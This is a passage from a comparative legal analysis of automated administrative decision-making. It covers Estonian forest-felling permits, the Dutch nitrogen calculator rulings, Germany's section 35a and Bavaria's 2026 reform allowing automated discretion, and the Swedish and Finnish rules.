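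Instead, parliament introduced the ten-day wait after registration, which took effect on 1 July 2024. The Board and the Ministry of Climate argued that this satisfied the court's demand. The Supreme Court had already rejected the idea on 10 June 2024, in the dispute over a forest buffer against mining noise. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the authority to hear third parties before it decides, and the Board must make reasonable efforts to involve them.

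Whether a neighbour objects before or after registration determines who has to act. If the objection comes before, the Board has to consider it and give reasons if it disagrees. After registration, the permit exists, and the neighbour has to bring a court case within days to keep the trees standing. Someone with a good objection, such as a birdwatcher who has seen a nest, may lack the money and legal knowledge to do that.

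The June judgment also shows a weakness in the right to be heard. The court found that the Board should have heard the neighbour but left the permit in force. Noise on his land would stay below the legal limit even without the trees, so the mistake could not have changed the result. This reasoning is reasonable for noise, which can be measured, but riskier for unrecorded nature, where a court may have to guess what people would have reported if the Board had asked them.

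Practice has changed somewhat since then. On 19 June 2024 an owner gave notice of clear-cuts in five stands on the Rakvere property, and the register extract from Keskkonnaamet (2024) shows that the Board registered two of them the same day. When notifications for the same five stands came in again in September 2025, the Board took 12 days to register those two. The other three took about three weeks both times. One property proves little about the whole country, but 12 days, unlike same-day registration, would leave room for a ten-day objection period.

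The reasons on the permits have changed less. In both years, the extract justifies registration with a standard sentence that the notification meets the requirements of the Forest Act. RASK reports that, in a dispute over clear-cutting a forest park inside a settlement, the Supreme Court required the Board to redesign its electronic system so that each permit gives reasons and explains how to challenge it. A sentence that fits every permit hardly gives reasons for any particular one. The statute may be partly responsible, since it expressly requires written reasons for refusing a notification but not for registering one.

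The 2024 amendments also made permits last longer. The Rakvere permits from June 2024 ran for one year, and those from 2025 run for two. A longer permit gives the owner more freedom to choose the right season, but it also adds another spring in which an eagle could build a nest after the checks are finished.

### Time limits and the right to complain

On 16 December 2021 the Board gave RMK permits to clear-cut two hectares of the Käo forest in Elva, a municipality in southern Estonia. An association called Päästame Eesti Metsad ("Let's save Estonia's forests") went to court on 21 January 2022, 36 days later. The Board argued that the usual 30-day time limit had started when the permits appeared in the forest register.

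The Supreme Court disagreed, according to Riigikohus' *Keskkonnaühendus vaidlustas Elva metsa raieload tähtaegselt* (2022). Estonia issues hundreds of logging permits a day, and an association cannot be expected to know of them all as soon as they appear. The register was hard to use and gave associations no effective way to find permits in green networks or near protected areas. A state-funded data service allowed large searches but sent no alerts, and the court held that associations do not have to develop the missing software themselves. The 30-day limit would have applied if the Board had notified the association directly, for example because of its close ties to the area. Otherwise a complaint is in time if the association files it without unreasonable delay after learning of the permit.

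The court accepted that this leaves loggers uncertain, because a complaint could arrive long after the permit. It suggested that parliament could treat publication in the register as formal notice if it also made the information easier to find. The ruling settled only the time limit for complaints, and it came almost a year after the permits were issued. If the permits ran for twelve months, like the Rakvere permits of 2024, they had about a week left when the association won the right to have its complaint heard.

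This ruling is in some tension with the court's later view that an entry in the information system is sufficient notice. If the Board received 200 notifications every working day, a ten-day objection period would leave about 1,500 of them open at any time. An association could monitor that many only with a search tool that filters by habitat and sends alerts. Without one, associations would be about as badly informed as they were in 2022, despite the formal notice.

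Associations also have to act quickly once they know about a permit. In March 2024, in a dispute over the Juuliku forest, Tallinn Administrative Court held that 30 days is long enough for an environmental organisation to judge whether a permit infringes its rights, and that such organisations have a heightened duty of care. The two rulings are compatible if the first is mainly about when the time limit starts and the second about how long it lasts.

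Under Estonian law, individuals can contest a felling only to defend their own rights, whereas the law presumes that an environmental association's rights are infringed if the decision concerns its field of activity. In the forest park case, the Board argued that RASK's client, a local resident, could not challenge somebody else's permit, but the Supreme Court held that the client could. Residents still cannot go to court on behalf of birds, however, and municipalities have only a limited right to complain. A remote forest with no close neighbours therefore depends almost entirely on an association noticing the felling.

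To avoid having to challenge each permit in time, Päästame Eesti Metsad asked the courts to prohibit the Board from registering any notification whose effects on Natura sites it had not properly assessed. The lower courts refused to hear the case on the ground that nobody could understand or carry out such an order. Riigikohus' *Raielubade keelamiseks esitatavad kaebused ei tohi olla liiga üldised* (2024) reports that the association partly succeeded on appeal. One complaint may cover many future permits, but it must identify the forests concerned, for example by listing land parcels or attaching a sufficiently precise map. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the association could specify the forests.

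It also recommended pilot cases on typical situations, whose outcome would bind the parties in similar cases later. This suits automated decisions fairly well, because if one rule in the program produced a thousand permits, one judgment on that rule could in principle settle them all. A pilot case is less useful when an orchid record is missing, because the next missing record will concern another species on another plot.

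### Suspending a permit in time

An association that complains early enough can ask for interim relief, and Estonian courts do grant it. In April 2024 Tallinn Circuit Court considered permits to clear forest in corridors 30 metres wide for roads at Nursipalu, a military training area. The defence authorities said vehicles needed room to stop beside the road and practise driving off it, but the planning documents did not mention this. The court thought the complaint had a reasonable chance of success and temporarily limited clearing to a width of 15 metres, so road building could continue while half of each corridor stayed wooded.

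The court assessed whether the suspension itself was proportionate. It weighed the defence interest against the conservation interest and found a milder measure than stopping everything. It could do this only because somebody had brought a complaint that identified the missing justification.

The Board can also stop a felling that it has permitted. Riigikohus' *Linnurikkas metsas raierahu jõustamiseks ei pea linde loendama* (2026) reports on two companies with valid permits that had started work in spring 2021 and contested temporary restrictions protecting nesting birds. The Supreme Court dismissed their complaints in January 2026 and held that the Board does not have to count the birds in a bird-rich forest before enforcing such restrictions. This power is valuable because the Board does not have to wait for a neighbour or an association to act, although an official must still find out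 about the felling while there are trees left to protect.

### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

The Netherlands automated a decision whose environmental harm is much harder to see than the loss of a forest. Nitrogen from livestock, traffic and industry settles on heaths, bogs and dunes, where it helps grasses crowd out plants that need poor soil. One farm's contribution is usually too small to notice, and someone who sees a heath turning to grass cannot tell which of several hundred farms to complain about.

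The Dutch government's nitrogen programme, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), began in July 2015. The government estimated how far cleaner technology and other measures would reduce nitrogen deposition in the coming years, and let new projects use part of the expected reduction before it happened. It called this allowance "deposition room". A calculator called AERIUS worked out how much each project needed. A farmer entered the location, the number of animals and the type of housing, and the software estimated the emissions, modelled how they would spread and calculated the extra deposition on each protected site in moles of nitrogen (14 grams each) per hectare per year.

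The result largely determined what the farmer had to do. Up to 0.05 moles, the project needed neither a permit nor a notification. Between 0.05 and 1 mole, most types of project needed only a notification. Above 1 mole, the farmer needed a permit, and the authority had to allot deposition room to the project. If small projects had used up 95% of the room reserved for them at a site, the 1-mole limit dropped to 0.05 moles.

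Unlike the Estonian software, AERIUS kept a running total, so ten farms adding 0.9 moles each could not go unnoticed merely because each stayed below the limit. Judgement was needed to forecast how far deposition would fall and to decide how much of that fall to allot to new activities, but not to apply the thresholds once they were fixed. But below the limit there was no permit, so an environmental group had nothing to challenge in the individual case.

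Objectors challenged the programme through the permits that did exist. In its judgment of 17 May 2017, the administrative law division of the Raad van State, the Dutch Council of State, examined the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme's figures, particularly the expected fall in deposition and the amount of deposition room (Raad van State, 2017). The court recognised that partly automated decisions can put objectors at a disadvantage, because objectors cannot check the assumptions built into the software. It required the responsible ministers to publish those choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on their own initiative, in a form accessible to third parties.

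Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complains that Dutch law journals discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but overlooked this part. This part adds something important to the Estonian approach. Pilving and Mikiver do not want judges to study source code, and the Dutch court did not ask for that either. A list of assumptions is more useful to an ecologist than code, and she can dispute a forecast of falling emissions without reading the program. Publishing the assumptions in advance also lets outsiders challenge them once for all permits, before anyone has built a cattle shed.

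Before deciding whether to strike down the PAS, the court asked the EU Court in Luxembourg whether the programme complied with the Habitats Directive (Raad van State, *Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak stelt vragen aan Europees Hof over PAS*, 2017). In a later ruling, Raad van State (2018) repeated its position that a pending question to the EU Court is not in itself a sufficient reason to grant interim relief. The court had to consider the risk of irreversible harm case by case, even though the doubt about the programme applied to every permit based on it.

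The EU Court ruled on 7 November 2018, in joined cases C-293/17 and C-294/17, that a state may assess nitrogen for a whole programme in advance and then authorise individual projects on that basis, and may exempt small projects from individual approval. But the advance assessment must show beyond reasonable scientific doubt that the projects will not harm the protected sites. The state may not count the benefits of future measures if those benefits are uncertain at the time of the assessment.

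The PAS could not meet that condition, because it had allocated deposition room based on improvements that were only expected. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State held that authorities could no longer use the PAS as a basis for permission, and it also struck down the exemption for projects below the limit. Permits that could no longer be appealed remained valid. More than 3,000 projects that had relied on a notification were left without a valid permit, although their owners had followed the rules and the calculator's results. Legislation in 2021 required the state to legalise these projects, but most were still unresolved when the original deadline passed in early 2025.

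### The precautionary argument for a person

The case for having an official look first is that a harmful felling allowed by the software removes a habitat for a century, which is worse than the time and perhaps money an owner loses when an official delays a harmless one. The precautionary principle in environmental law allows an authority to act against such a risk before it has full proof.

Robert Alexy's weighing formula can show how small a risk of habitat loss may be and still justify a check. Suppose a delay is certain and counts as 1, and losing a habitat counts as 26, the ratio of new protection to lost forest in the Rail Baltic case. If both principles have the same general importance, a check is justified once the probability of such a loss exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. The threshold for a forest like that one would be even lower, because protecting a hectare permanently costs much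 more than delaying a felling for three weeks. For a young spruce plantation with no known rare species, the loss counts for far less, and the same argument might not justify any delay.

Estonian courts limit the argument in a similar way. The Supreme Court held in March 2024 that precaution does not require an authority to exclude every speculative doubt, since otherwise every project near a Natura site would need a full assessment. The objector does not have to prove that harm will occur, but must raise a scientifically credible doubt. Two months later, Tallinn Circuit Court applied this test to felling for a housing development in Tartu. The complainants feared that flooding would damage the habitat of amphibians that protected birds eat, but the court did not find this doubt credible. The test is a sensible filter for objections, but it protects a site only if someone with the necessary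 knowledge hears of the felling beforehand.

The Rail Baltic permits suggest that an official's presence is not enough. The Board had taken part in choosing the replacement forests and knew about the planned restrictions. RMK knew too, and justified its applications by saying that the restrictions were not yet official. Whether an official or the software approved each permit, the Board's knowledge did not affect the result. The National Audit Office told the Board to take account of decisive information even before anyone has entered it in EELIS, the nature database. An official, unlike the software, can do this by asking a colleague, but this helps only if the Board's procedures require someone to ask.

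The EU Court's ruling allows people to do the precautionary work in advance for a whole class of projects, much as the Board could for standard fellings in a green network. The ruling requires a very high standard of evidence, which the Dutch state failed to meet for nitrogen despite years of modelling. That standard may be easier to meet for activities with more local and less cumulative effects, such as light thinning. Where a forest has no recent survey, there is a strong case for involving an official before the decision, because the official can send someone to inspect the site.

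### What the remedies would cost

A waiting period is the least burdensome remedy for most owners. Ten days is little more than 1% of a two-year permit, and 30 days, the full period in which someone notified directly can complain, is about 4%. If the public can object while the Board is checking the notification, a ten-day notice period may not delay the owner beyond the 15 working days that the Board already has, though the owner would lose the chance of an answer within seconds.

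A month's delay matters more for some fellings. If sanitary felling is delayed, disease or pests could spread through the forest that the delay was supposed to protect. Seasonal rules can also lengthen the delay. In one lesser spotted eagle case, the law kept people out of the habitat from 15 March to 31 August, so an owner who planned to fell there in early March and had to wait 30 days could not start until September. Parliament could reasonably exempt urgent sanitary felling, perhaps requiring a photograph of the diseased trees, and owners of other forests can file earlier.

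Automatic suspension whenever someone objects would protect forests much better, but it would let anyone stop any felling with a short email. If the suspension lasted until a final judgment, many permits would expire before the owner could use them. Estonian and Dutch courts have refused to suspend permits wholesale, even where they had serious doubts about the system that produced them. In 2025 the Estonian climate minister proposed a narrower version for areas intended to offset damage elsewhere. Once such an area is in EELIS, an authority could suspend a permit application affecting it for up to 28 months while the state decides whether to protect the land. This is longer than a logging permit lasts, but it would affect only forests that the authorities have already singled out.

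A short automatic suspension seems a better compromise. If an objector names a specific fact, such as a nest or a missing assessment, the felling would stop until an official has answered the objection, for at most perhaps ten days. After that the permit would take effect again unless a court ordered otherwise. The owner would face a known delay, and the objector would get a decision from a person in time to seek interim relief. Associations could still file weak objections in bulk, so the official would need the power to reject them the same day.

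The third remedy, human review of irreversible measures only, could save officials' time, but it is hard to decide which measures are irreversible. Clear-cutting is the natural candidate, but of the 62 hectares that RMK felled in the planned capercaillie areas, 45 were thinned and only 12 were clear-cut. If only clear-cuts had gone to an official, most of that felling would have been allowed without human review. The test would have to depend on the habitat as well as the type of felling, and the system often lacks habitat data. The age of the last survey might serve as a substitute, so that the program would pass a notification to an official if nobody had surveyed an old forest for ten years.

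Each of these reviews takes staff time, and in July 2024 the Chancellor of Justice was already dealing with a complaint that the Board was processing notifications too slowly. Owners have paid a fee for the review since that month, so they can fairly expect a prompt answer, but they also need one that will remain valid. A Dutch farmer who built a cattle shed in 2016 relied on a notification instead of going through a permit procedure. Three years later, he had a loan and no valid permission to keep cows in the shed.

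## Germany: no full automation where there is discretion

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, reprinted in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This restriction applies however capable the software is, whether it is a simple rule-based program or a language model. Estonia, by contrast, allows a program to make a discretionary decision if it can do the weighing that the law requires.

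"Wholly" in section 35a means that no person handles any step of the case. The section therefore does not apply when an official confirms a program's proposal on a discretionary matter, even if she spends only ten seconds on it. She may still breach the separate duty to exercise discretion, but such a breach is much harder to prove.

The Act had long contained easier rules for decisions that an authority makes with the help of automatic equipment, and Ludwigs and Velling list exceptions from the duties to hear the person, observe the usual form and give reasons. A 2016 law to modernise tax procedure also added section 35a to the Act, with effect from 1 January 2017. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, calls section 35a the turning point because it recognised the fully automated administrative act.

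The section is part of a federal statute, but state authorities carry out most federal law in Germany, and they follow their own state's procedure act. The section also doesn't cover taxes and social benefits, which have separate codes.

### The two conditions

Under the first condition, an authority may fully automate decisions only if a statute, an ordinance or a by-law permits this in its field. An internal instruction is not enough. A typical permission is Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets the regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices fully automatically, provided there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

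This provision repeats the second condition, which section 35a already contains. The repetition has some use because section 35a is an ordinary statute, and a more specific statute may depart from it. The ban binds authorities but not parliament, which could allow automated discretion in a particular field if the constitution and European Union law permit it.

The second condition covers a margin of assessment as well as discretion. A margin of assessment concerns the legal requirements for acting. German courts normally decide for themselves what an indefinite legal concept means and whether the facts meet it. In a few fields, such as exam marking and the appraisal of civil servants, they accept the authority's judgement within limits.

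Outside those fields, a term such as "permanently lives" gives the authority no margin in the legal sense, even if it is hard to apply. If another provision permitted automation, section 35a would not stop a program from deciding whether a girl who spends her school terms abroad permanently lives in the country. The ban therefore depends on how closely courts review a decision, which is a poor measure of how hard the decision is for software.

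### Taxes and social benefits

Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code use a different test: both allow full automation unless there is cause for an official to handle the individual case. Neither requires a further legal provision or mentions discretion. Guckelberger explains that the authority itself decides whether to automate, and that the legislature regarded tax and social law as particularly suitable. Tax offices screen returns electronically for cases that need an official.

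It is unclear what this wording means for discretionary decisions. One could argue that discretion always gives cause for an official to step in, which would in effect restore the ban. On a looser reading, there is cause only if something about the case is unusual. Suppose a benefits office has discretion to let people repay an overpayment in instalments. Only the looser reading would allow its program to offer everyone who owes €600 twelve payments of €50, with an official taking over when somebody explains that she cannot afford them.

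The Fiscal Code supports the looser reading in one respect. A tax program may attach ancillary terms to an assessment, such as a reservation of later review, if the finance ministry has ordered this by general instruction. Reserving a review is normally discretionary, so the ministry exercises that discretion once for a whole class of taxpayers. Section 35a has no comparable exception.

### Facts that the form leaves out

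An authority that uses automatic equipment must also consider factual statements by a party that matter to the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not pick up. This duty is in section 24 of the general Act, and in social law it is part of section 31a itself. A bill printed by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's parliament, copies the duty and section 35a into state law.

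Under this duty, an authority cannot ignore what a person writes because the authority's form has no field for it, though the duty does not expressly require an official to read the statement. For example, if a man owes a fee only for a flat he occupies, and he writes that a fire made it uninhabitable in March, the authority must consider the fire even if the population register still lists him there.

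But he has to know that the fire matters and have a chance to mention it. A tax return gives him that chance, but a notice that an authority sends on its own initiative may not, because the older exceptions let the authority skip the hearing when it uses automatic equipment. He might then have to report the fire by challenging a decision already made. The duty also covers only statements by a party to the procedure, and a neighbour who knows of an eagle's nest is often not a party unless the authority brings him into the case.

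### Whether weighing a case needs a person

In July 2026, the association of Bavaria's administrative judges (Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen, 2026) defended the ban against the state government's plan to allow automated discretion. The association considered it highly doubtful that an AI system based on probabilities could properly weigh the interests in a specific case. It also doubted that such a system could give the reasons the law requires for a discretionary decision.

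The judges' third objection concerns judicial review. A German court checks whether the authority stayed within the legal limits of its discretion and used it for the intended purpose, but does not replace the authority's discretion with its own. To do this, the court needs to know which considerations led to the decision. The judges ask which considerations they should examine if nobody can tell how the AI system reached its conclusion.

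The doubt about ability is weaker than it would have been in 2016, because recent language models did well on the JusticeAxis test. The objection about review is stronger, because the reasons a model writes, like those an official gives, may be fluent without describing what produced the result. Neither objection has much force against an expert system, because a judge can read its rules and decide whether they are lawful.

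Some opponents object to full automation however capable the software is. In the Bavarian debate, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats said that people need decisions made with understanding, not the results of a calculation. Stefan Löw of the AfD, a right-wing party, said that only humans can weigh interests. Florian Herrmann, the minister who runs the state chancellery, replied that people are fallible too and make decisions that courts overturn. His reply addresses accuracy but not Arnold's objection, since Arnold would presumably want a person to decide even if the person made slightly more mistakes.

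### Guidelines and single lawful outcomes

A better argument against the ban is that officials already rely on guidelines when they exercise discretion. A caseworker with 2,000 grant applications applies her ministry's guideline on who should receive how much, rather than weighing each application from scratch. If her decisions count as discretionary, it is hard to see why a program that applied the same guideline to the same facts would do something fundamentally different.

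German law supports this argument up to a point. If an authority has followed its guideline in 300 cases, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment requires it to do the same in the 301st, unless that case differs in a relevant way. Lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. The statute still contains the word "may", but only one outcome is lawful. Danger can have a similar effect. If a wall is about to fall onto a pavement, the authority must act, though it may still have a choice between propping the wall up and ordering its removal.

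The Federal Administrative Court has also developed a doctrine of "intended" discretion, under which a statute favours one outcome in ordinary cases. If a recipient spends a public grant on the wrong purpose, the authority should normally revoke it and has to explain how it weighed the relevant considerations only where the circumstances are unusual.

Whether section 35a allows automation in these situations depends on when discretion exists. On one reading, no discretion remains once only one outcome is lawful, so a program may issue the decision. On the other, discretion exists whenever the statute says "may", and an official has to exercise it to find out that only one outcome is lawful. The first reading is attractive where the law alone narrows the choice for a whole class of cases. It works less well where the facts narrow it, because someone must first establish, rather than have the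 program assume, that nothing distinguishes the 301st application from the other 300.

The problem is clearer when a guideline allows no exceptions. Suppose a town has room for 40 stalls at its Christmas market and receives 60 applications. Its guideline awards points for range of goods, local origin and taking part in each of the last five years. A candle maker who missed one year because of cancer treatment ranks 41st. An official could count her earlier years or decide that the gap should not matter, but a program that applies the guideline without exception would reject her.

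An official who did the same because she thought the guideline left her no choice would also act unlawfully. German courts hold that an authority that wrongly believes itself bound has failed to exercise its discretion at all. Applying the exceptionless guideline to the candle maker therefore does not count as exercising discretion, whether a program or an official does it. For an applicant with no unusual circumstances, the program and a careful official would reach the same result, which the guarantee of equal treatment may even require.

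The guideline argument therefore justifies automating ordinary cases only if unusual ones go to someone who may depart from the guideline. The Estonian Supreme Court allows something close to this. Section 35a forbids even that, because the program would still issue the ordinary discretionary decisions alone. The ban covers more than its best justification supports, but it is easy to apply because a lawyer can tell from the statute whether there is discretion, without knowing anything about the software.

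A draft AI act for the state of Hesse would partly adopt the guideline argument. According to NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), the draft permits fully automated AI decisions but excludes those that involve discretion, unless the authority has a settled practice of exercising that discretion. It also imposes a duty to give reasons where the use is high-risk or involves profiling. The stated motive of a bill in the Hessischer Landtag, apparently the same draft, is that staff are scarce, simple decisions take too much time, and complex ones pile up.

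A settled practice is a better basis for a program than a guideline alone, because it includes the exceptions that officials have made. But officials have to keep it up to date. After five years of automated decisions, the only recent practice would be the program's own output, and nobody would have decided whether a new kind of hardship deserves an exception.

### Decisions that breach the ban

A decision that breaches section 35a is normally unlawful but still takes effect. Under the Act's general rules, an administrative act is void only if its defect is both particularly serious and obvious, and recipients can rarely tell from a printed notice that no official took part. They have to challenge the decision, usually within a month, or it becomes final.

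The outcome of the challenge probably depends on which condition the authority breached. Suppose it automated a bound decision without the necessary legal provision, but the program calculated the fee correctly. The Act does not allow a court to annul a decision solely for a procedural fault that obviously did not affect the result. If the court treats the lack of a legal provision as such a fault, the fee stands.

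If the program took a discretionary decision, the authority is in a worse position, because it may add to its reasoning during the court case but cannot exercise discretion there for the first time. Even a careful justification is therefore too late if an official writes it after the court complaint arrives, unless only one outcome was lawful. An official who considers an administrative objection before the case goes to court can still reconsider the matter and repair the fault. Bavaria has abolished this objection stage for many decisions, including those on building permits.

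Disputes about automated discretion may be rare, since the obvious candidates for full automation are bound decisions, such as those on fees and taxes. The Bavarian judges' letter cites no judgment on section 35a and relies on the wording of the statute. The Federal Administrative Court rulings it cites concern public hearings and objections by third parties.

### What the states have changed

Most states have adopted section 35a, according to Guckelberger. North Rhine-Westphalia's version, as published in Lexmea's *VwVfG NRW Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz NRW*, is identical to the federal text. Officials in states that have copied the section face the same ban when they apply state law and, for the most part, when they carry out federal law.

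Baden-Württemberg has considered making it easier to automate decisions that involve no discretion. A consultation draft on the Beteiligungsportal Baden-Württemberg (2025), the state's participation website, would allow automated administrative acts, including those that use AI, where there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The bill that later reached the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg keeps that restriction. Under the draft, the state's E-Government Act would set the procedural conditions. The proposal seems to replace separate permissions for each field with a general one, which would relax the first condition of section 35a and leave the second in place.

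Bavaria has gone much further. On 19 May 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Bayern* (2026) reported that a cabinet draft would let AI make discretionary decisions. The bill, Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), followed on 15 July. It adds a sentence to the state's procedure act that lets an authority issue an administrative act wholly by automatic means, with no exception for discretion. A second new sentence permits fully automated procedures and the use of AI unless other rules, such as the constitution or European Union law, provide otherwise. The state parliament has since passed the act with the votes of the governing CSU and Freie Wähler.

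In its reasons, the government calls both sentences clarifications, which would mean that automated discretion was already lawful in Bavaria. But Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*, a news agency report on the vote, says that until now an official had to decide every such case.

Herrmann suggested starting with grants and procurement, admission to markets, and simple building permits. The government also mentioned events and vehicle registration. The new power is hardly needed for simple building permits or vehicle registration, because a legislature could have authorised their automation under the federal model. Both are largely bound decisions. In Bavaria, for example, a builder has a right to a permit if the project complies with the rules that the authority must check. Grants and admission to markets are more significant, because there the authority chooses between applicants.

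Johannes Becher of the Greens called the act a blank cheque for AI and said it lacked both restrictions and the transparency citizens need. He accepted AI in standard procedures but wanted people to decide where experience and tact matter. Markus Saller of the Freie Wähler answered that one should not define and regulate the subject to death. Becher is right that the new sentences themselves contain no limits, but the bill's explanatory memorandum refers to some in Bavaria's Digital Act, which requires authorities to check their automatic systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and economy, and to back up the use of AI with controls and legal remedies.

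Regular checks do not help the candle maker in the year the town turns her away. The federal duty to consider facts that an automatic procedure would miss might have helped her, but Bavaria's version of section 24 appears to have no equivalent. The bill adds a different rule to that section, which lets an authority in permit cases consider only sufficiently concrete facts when it examines third parties' objections. Authorities still have a general duty to consider all the circumstances of a case, so a court could reach much the same result as under the federal rule, but the federal wording gives people a clearer argument.

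Another safeguard in the Digital Act helps prevent irreversible harm. In Germany, a challenge normally suspends a decision unless a statute or an order of the authority makes the decision enforceable immediately. A Bavarian authority may not enforce a fully automated decision immediately without statutory authorisation. If a program ordered the demolition of a garden shed, the owner's challenge would therefore suspend the demolition while the court considered the case. A neighbour who objects to a building permit has less protection, because under federal building law her challenge does not suspend the permit. She would have to ask a court for interim relief, much like the neighbour of an Estonian forest.

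Opponents also predicted many lawsuits. Arnold said that the reform would merely move bureaucracy into the courts, and the judges' association denied that it reduced bureaucracy, because the list of things to check stays the same. A program could still work through that list faster than an official. Whether automation saves work overall depends on how many people sue. In the fields where Bavaria has no objection stage, a dissatisfied applicant's first formal remedy is a court case.

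The federal ban remains in force for now. The government is preparing a bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act and aims to put it to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. The planned measures concern applications that count as complete, and permits that count as granted, when an authority does not respond in time (Bundesregierung, 2026). A permit granted this way takes effect without any person or machine weighing the case, which makes it harder to argue that German law always requires human judgement. Defenders of the ban can answer that the deadline at least gives an official time to open the file and refuse, whereas a program can issue a permit before any official knows about the application.

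## Sweden and Finland: a general permission and a limited one

Swedish law permits authorities to automate discretionary decisions, which section 35a of the German act forbids. Under section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official may take a decision alone, several may take it together, or the authority may take it automatically. The section makes no exception for discretionary decisions. Finland's general rules, which date from 2023, are much narrower. A Finnish authority may decide automatically only if the case requires no individual consideration, or if an official has already carried out that consideration.

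Suppose both countries had the same rules on social assistance. The law fixes €500 a month for daily living, adds the applicant's rent and subtracts her income. It also covers other costs that are reasonably necessary. A woman with a rent of €600 and an income of €300 applies, and a program can easily work out that she should receive €800. She also asks for €240 because she paid a kennel €30 a night to look after her dog while she spent eight nights in hospital. Whether the kennel cost was reasonably necessary depends on facts such as whether a neighbour could have taken the dog.

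### Why Sweden chose a general permission

Section 28 changed less than its wording suggests. The drafters of the previous act, from 1986, already assumed that the act applied when authorities used computers, although no section mentioned computers. It was less clear whether an authority also needed permission in the statute for its own field, as it does in Germany, and Section 28 settled that it does not.

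Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, report another explanation for the light legislation in most Nordic countries. Administrative law there is meant to be technology-neutral, so an authority must follow the same principles however it reaches a decision. On this view, a special rule on discretion would add little, because an authority that uses a program unable to weigh the relevant interests would already be breaching the ordinary rules.

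Those ordinary rules are fairly demanding. Sections 5–8 of the Government of Sweden's English translation, *The Administrative Procedure Act (2017:900)* (2017), contain the basic principles of good administration. Section 5 includes a proportionality test much like the three steps described earlier. Later sections require the authority to investigate a case as far as its nature demands, let the party comment on important material before the decision, and give reasons.

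If a Swedish program has no rule for kennels and refuses the €240, the refusal is probably unlawful, because nobody investigated whether the woman needed the kennel. But if the program could ask her about neighbours, assess the answer and explain the result, section 28 would let it decide the whole application.

The Estonian Supreme Court reached a similar position in Päraküla, but it also explained what that position meant for the authority's software. Swedish courts have not yet addressed the limits of automated decisions, according to the legal scholar Jane Reichel, whom Mäntylä and colleagues cite. A Swedish agency must therefore decide for itself when its ordinary duties rule out using a program.

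### Municipalities and Trelleborg

Section 28 did not settle the question for municipalities, which handle social assistance in Sweden. Under section 2 of the Act, sections 23–49, including section 28, do not apply to local decisions whose legality residents can ask a court to examine, such as a council's decision to sell land. An applicant for social assistance has an ordinary right of appeal, so this exemption does not cover her case.

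The obstacle there was the Local Government Act, which let a municipal committee delegate decisions to its members or to employees but did not mention computer programs. In July 2022, Parliament allowed municipalities and regions to automate decisions too.

Trelleborg, a municipality on the south coast, had started long before that. From 2017 it used a fairly simple expert system to decide applications for social assistance without an official's involvement. A union that represents social workers complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises public authorities. A journalist requested the program's source code under Sweden's rules on public access to documents. When the municipality refused, he went to court and won.

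Under the Swedish ruling on the source code, anyone who can read code could find out how the program treats an expense it does not recognise. The Estonian courts have not offered applicants this access. But the code would not show why the municipality chose that treatment, or whether anyone had thought about people in hospital. The ruling also did not settle whether municipalities may use a program to judge what a person reasonably needs.

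Poor records make such questions harder to answer. The Swedish National Audit Office (2020) examined the social insurance, tax and transport agencies, which together made 80% of government agencies' automated decisions. The auditors found that automation sped up decisions without raising administrative costs, and that the cost of handling parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's permits fell. They also found shortcomings in the documentation. If an agency has not recorded why its program treats an expense in a certain way, an official who later wants to correct the rule may have to guess its purpose.

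None of the decisions used artificial intelligence, so at the time of the audit agencies were using only part of the freedom that section 28 gives them. The good results come mostly from the kind of software that Finland also allows, and they are weak evidence of how well a program would exercise discretion. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman published a report on automated decisions in 2022. Mäntylä and colleagues list assessing discrimination risks among the problems that supervisory authorities have found.

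### The Finnish objections

Finland also automated decisions before it had legislated for them. The Tax Administration and Kela, the social insurance institution, both issued large numbers of routine decisions by computer, although the Administrative Procedure Act did not mention automated decisions. Finland's constitution requires the exercise of public power to have a basis in law, guarantees good administration, and makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts.

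The last guarantee caused the most trouble. An official who deliberately or carelessly breaks the law can face criminal charges, and an individual can demand that the official be punished. If a program refuses an application, it is much less clear who made the decision.

The Finnish immigration service proposed making its manager responsible for its automated decisions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which examines whether bills comply with the constitution, rejected this in a 2019 opinion, finding such responsibility only formal and artificial. The committee had already raised concerns about automated decisions in three opinions from 2018, and it called for general legislation instead of separate solutions for each agency.

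The ombudsman's decision on automated tax assessment followed in 2019. The Tax Administration had assigned responsibility to "process owners", the officials in charge of a whole type of procedure. The ombudsman found this too indirect to satisfy the constitution, according to Mäntylä and colleagues. The decision also covered legal remedies and the guidance taxpayers receive, for instance from chatbots. According to a committee report of Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, the deputy ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, another supervisor of legality, found that the automated procedures of the Tax Administration and Kela lacked the necessary basis in law.

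Their objection to process owners is understandable. A process owner who answers for 500,000 tax assessments has read almost none of them. If a taxpayer loses a deduction because a programmer misunderstood the statute, the process owner may have done nothing wrong personally, and the programmer has no official responsibility for the result.

Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that the other Nordic countries have paid less attention to responsibility than Finland because their systems depend less on the liability of individual officials. Denmark, for example, can fine a public authority for breaching data protection law. At the time of their article, Finland could not, though its Ministry of Justice was considering a change.

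### What chapter 8b requires

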